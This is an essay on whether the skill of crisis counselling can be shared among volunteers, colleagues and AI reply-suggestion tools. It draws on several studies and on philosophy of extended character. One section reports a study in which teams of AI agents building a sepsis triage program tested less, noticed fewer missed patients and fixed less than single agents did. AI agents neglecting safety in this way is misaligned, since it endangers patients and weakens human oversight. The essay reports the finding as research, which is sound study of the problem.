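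Alfano and Skorburg call character embedded if it depends heavily on a person's surroundings, and extended if some of those surroundings are part of it. Their test comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time. Two systems are coupled if the state of each keeps altering the settings that govern how the other changes. They count something as an extension only if this influence is continuous and roughly equal in both directions. One of their examples is a parasite that destroys a fish's tongue and then takes its place, so that each animal's feeding depends on the other.

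A student who does badly in an exam because she is worried about a stereotype does not meet the test of mutual influence. The stereotype affects her far more than her mark affects the stereotype, so her disposition is only embedded. Close friends can meet the test. Suppose Anna is tempted to cancel a visit to her aunt, but imagines what her friend Ben would think and goes. If she has misjudged his view, he will tell her, and she will judge it more accurately next time. She does the same for him. Over the years, each friend's expectations make the other more reliable.

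Critics of such views say that affecting something isn't the same as being part of it. Alfano and Skorburg offer equal influence as the answer, but it doesn't seem to be enough. Two tennis players who practise together every week may shape each other's game about equally, yet neither player's backhand is part of the other's. If one moved away, the other would still have her backhand. Similarly, Anna would still be kind on the day Ben emigrated, though she might become less reliable without him.

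The weaker claim that character is embedded is easier to accept and still useful. If it is true, a crisis line should consider who works together, because a volunteer is probably more likely to ask about suicide if her colleagues expect her to.

### Dividing up a conversation on a crisis line

Suppose Maya volunteers on a crisis line that people contact by text. At two in the morning a man writes that he has fallen out with his brother, but that it won't matter after the weekend. Maya has to notice the last phrase, interpret it, choose a reply, deliver it, and put things right if he takes it badly. Other people and things could help her with most of this:

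| Step | Script | Supervisor | Colleague | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing "after the weekend" | Can list warning signs | Can check some chats | Can spot it if Maya shows him the chat | Can scan every message |
| Interpreting it | Can say "If in doubt, ask" | Can advise on hard cases | Can suggest other meanings | Can suggest meanings, but only from the text |
| Choosing words | Can supply a standard question | Can suggest wording | Can suggest wording | Can draft a whole reply |
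| Delivering them | No | Only by taking over | Only by taking over | Can send a text, or speak in an artificial voice |
| Correcting errors | Can supply an apology | Can review the chat the next day | Can warn her if he is watching | Can flag a reply that seems curt |

Much of this help depends on Maya realising she needs it. If she assumes the man is going on holiday on Monday, she won't ask a colleague what he meant. The steps also depend on one another. If she asks about suicide and he answers "forget it", that is evidence about what he meant, how her question sounded and what she should say next. Someone who handled only one of the steps couldn't make full use of his answer.

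On the telephone she would have less time, and her tone of voice would matter as much as her words. The work is therefore easiest to divide up in text, where researchers have tested software.

### Software that suggests what to say

*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which 300 volunteers from TalkLife, a peer-support website, each answered ten posts. While writing, 139 randomly chosen volunteers had help from a program that suggested changes, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!"

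Other TalkLife users found the assisted replies more empathic in 47 per cent of comparisons and the unassisted ones in 37 per cent, and rated the rest as equal. On an automated scale from 0 to 6, the assisted replies averaged 1.77 and the unassisted ones 1.48. The program was most useful to volunteers who said they found it hard to write supportive replies. Among them, those with the program scored 1.74 and those without it scored 1.25. Assisted volunteers who reported no difficulty scored only slightly higher, at 1.79.

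So software can do part of the work of choosing words, especially for people who struggle with it. But the trial left out most of what makes Maya's task hard. For safety, Sharma and colleagues removed posts about suicide and self-harm. The volunteers answered old posts, so nobody wrote back. The ratings measured how much empathy the replies expressed, not whether they comforted the people who wrote the posts.

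*Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2025) describes a later trial during real conversations on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. A tool searched 3,816 earlier chats that help-seekers had rated well and showed the counsellor what colleagues had written at the five most similar moments. The 27 counsellors who had the tool felt no better able to handle difficult situations than the 21 who didn't.

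Timing was a large part of the problem. Counsellors consulted the tool 152 times, not counting greetings and goodbyes, but only 64 of these were at a suitable moment. Often they had already replied, or the other person was still typing. Some may just have been trying it out. When the timing was right, the tool offered something usable 53 times out of 64. It worked best for short, common types of message, and less well for long or very personal ones.

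In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied a program that drafts whole replies for counsellors on a text-based crisis line in India. Almost all of the 56 counsellors who answered a survey found it helpful. The program sometimes helped counsellors notice things as well as word their replies. One counsellor had overlooked that a client's husband was absent until the program picked it up, and said that their "whole perspective changed".

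Pham and colleagues also examined 27,778 drafts that counsellors had substantially edited before sending. Counsellors removed a question from 55 per cent of them and an expression of empathy from 33 per cent, but added empathy to only 7 per cent. Experienced helpers often seem to want less explicit sympathy than software offers, which makes the scores in the TalkLife trial look less impressive. Some counsellors also deleted early questions to let the client lead, and complained that the program moved on to coping techniques too soon. The edits show that counsellors were still deciding how much to ask and how much sympathy to express, though the study didn't measure how clients fared, so we don't know whether the edits were improvements.

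### What the helper can't hand over

One argument for keeping the skill in the person is that whoever is in the conversation has to respond at the time. The Dutch trial supports this. Counsellors who could get good advice from a tool often looked for it at the wrong moment, and knowing when to look takes some of the judgement the tool was meant to supply.

The best reply is that a system can reduce the skill needed by the person in the conversation. Counsellors on the Dutch line took about 45 seconds to answer a message, which is long enough to read a suggestion. A warning could appear without Maya asking for it, and she could pass the man on to someone more experienced. She would still need enough skill to recognise good advice and fit it to what he had just written.

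McDowell's view that the virtues form a single sensitivity suggests another argument against shared competence. Suppose his swimming coach had two assistants, one who noticed only Kate's disappointment and one who noticed only Joan's right to the place. Neither could say which mattered more. A defender of shared competence can reply that one bearing can't fix a ship's position either, yet Hutchins's sailors manage by combining several. But the sailors have an exact method for this, because the ship is where the lines on the chart cross, and nobody has a similar method for combining disappointment with rights.

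Some person or group must therefore consider both together. A group could do this by talking until it reaches a decision, like Heersmink's engineers. A hospital ethics committee has time for that, but Maya doesn't. The argument doesn't show that every member of a group must be able to see the whole situation.

Someone must also answer for the result. Heersmink argues that only people can do this, because a device doesn't care about punishment or respond to threats. If a sailor forgets to calibrate his instrument and the ship hits a rock, the navy can hold the sailor, the navigator and the captain responsible, but not the instrument. However, a person can be answerable without being skilled. The director of a crisis line may be answerable for how it treats people even if he would be hopeless at talking to them. Brey adds that responsibility can be divided among several people once we know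 what each contributed. The need for someone to answer is therefore a good reason to keep people in charge, but only a weak reason to insist that one person has all the skill.

The last argument is that a person in distress may need somebody's attention as well as good advice. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, analysed 75,777 conversations on an Indian crisis line whose counsellors worked without AI. In 1,157 of them, the client suspected that the counsellor was a machine. Of these clients, 250 said they wanted a human and 2 said they wanted AI. It clearly mattered to some of them who was answering, but we can't infer from these figures what most people prefer, because the clients had contacted a line staffed by people, and those who didn't mind talking to a machine had less reason to raise the subject.

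A defender of shared competence can reply that people can give someone their attention while using words they didn't write. Few people mind that a friend didn't write the verse in a sympathy card, as long as she chose it with them in mind. One counsellor who used drafts in Pham's study worried that they were "still not my sentences". Maya still gives the man her attention if she reads his message carefully and sends a draft because it suits him, but not if she sends even a good draft without reading his message.

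Having a human counsellor isn't enough either. Shah and colleagues found that clients' suspicions were associated with human counsellors giving repetitive or impersonal replies and leaving questions unanswered.

### When each member does only their part

Systems can also fail when every member does an assigned job and nobody checks the whole. One cause is what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, best known from experiments in which people were less likely to help in an emergency if they thought others were present.

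Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar in teams of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to carry out tasks. In one experiment, agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to do both, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in a test group of 100 and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

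The study compared single agents with teams in which a manager divided the work among eight other agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and very small for the two least capable. But in a second experiment, on recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. We may therefore learn little about how a model will behave in a team by testing it alone.

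In the sepsis experiment, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it if they noticed. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three differences, the gap between teams and single agents shrank by 84 per cent. The same explanation worked less well for the news articles.

Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help, and a group chat helped only in some cases. In the sepsis experiment, telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't eliminate the gap either. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document about the safety of the whole system and appoint one agent to ensure that safety, with the authority to change anyone's work. On a crisis line, the equivalent might be a shift leader who can step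 into any conversation.

All the models came from one company, and another language model judged what the agents had done. How much safety the agents should have given up is also debatable, since the researchers simply took the single agent's choice as the standard. But the results are good evidence that competent members don't automatically make a competent team. Unlike the biased interviewers, who formed a fair panel, these agents formed teams that were less careful than each agent would have been alone. The remedy also gives some support to the view that competence must belong to an agent, because it left the work divided but made one agent responsible for the whole.

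Seth Lazar suggests that an AI system's coherent character may come from a model together with the software around it. The software could keep a record of what the system has promised and check each new reply against it. People do something similar when they keep a diary or ask a friend to hold them to a resolution. Such checks might reduce the large swings that Libert and colleagues produced by rewording a situation. But part of the system would still have to recognise when a promise applied. Coherence is also only part of good character, since a system could be consistently unkind.

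### Who loses the skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor uses the term "moral deskilling" for the loss of moral skills when technology takes away the chance to practise them. Machines had a similar effect on many crafts. If Aristotle is right that people become just by doing just acts, Maya may need to struggle through difficult conversations to get better at them. After three years of sending the software's drafts, she might do badly on a night when it failed, or when her own brother rang in tears.

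There is little direct evidence that this happens to counsellors. In Pham's survey, 70 per cent said the program had improved their skills, and newer counsellors agreed more strongly than experienced ones. But more than half of the 20 counsellors interviewed worried about losing skills or failing to develop them. One feared being unprepared for a move to telephone calls. These are opinions, and the study didn't test how well anyone worked without the program.

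Software can also give people practice. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, randomly divided 94 novice counsellors into two groups. Both practised by text with simulated patients, but only one group received AI feedback on what they wrote. That group got better at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said. The other group became less empathic. Louie and colleagues suggest this was because the simulated patients reacted in much the same way whether or not the counsellor showed empathy.

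The study session lasted only 75 minutes, and software scored the replies, so the trial doesn't show that anyone became better at helping real people. But it fits Kahneman and Klein's view that practice needs good feedback, since volunteers who practised without it seem to have learned the wrong lesson. So a volunteer's skill may grow if software comments on her own replies and may weaken if it writes them for her.

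A rival view is that institutions lose the capacity more than individuals do. Maya will still comfort her friends at weekends, whatever software she uses at work. But a crisis line that relies on the software's drafts may stop paying for trainers and stop pairing new volunteers with experienced ones. In ten years its volunteers might be as kind as ever, but there might be nobody left who can teach the work or judge the drafts. The Glasgow physicists learned to hang their sapphire by working alongside someone who already knew how, and an institution can lose that kind of knowledge when a few people retire.

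The two kinds of loss would need different remedies. Maya could protect her own skill by answering some messages without help. The crisis line would have to keep its trainers and supervisors even when the software seemed to make them unnecessary. It could also save the changes that experienced counsellors make to drafts and use them to teach newcomers. But the saved changes would show that a counsellor had deleted a question, for example, without showing why, so newcomers would still need someone who could explain.
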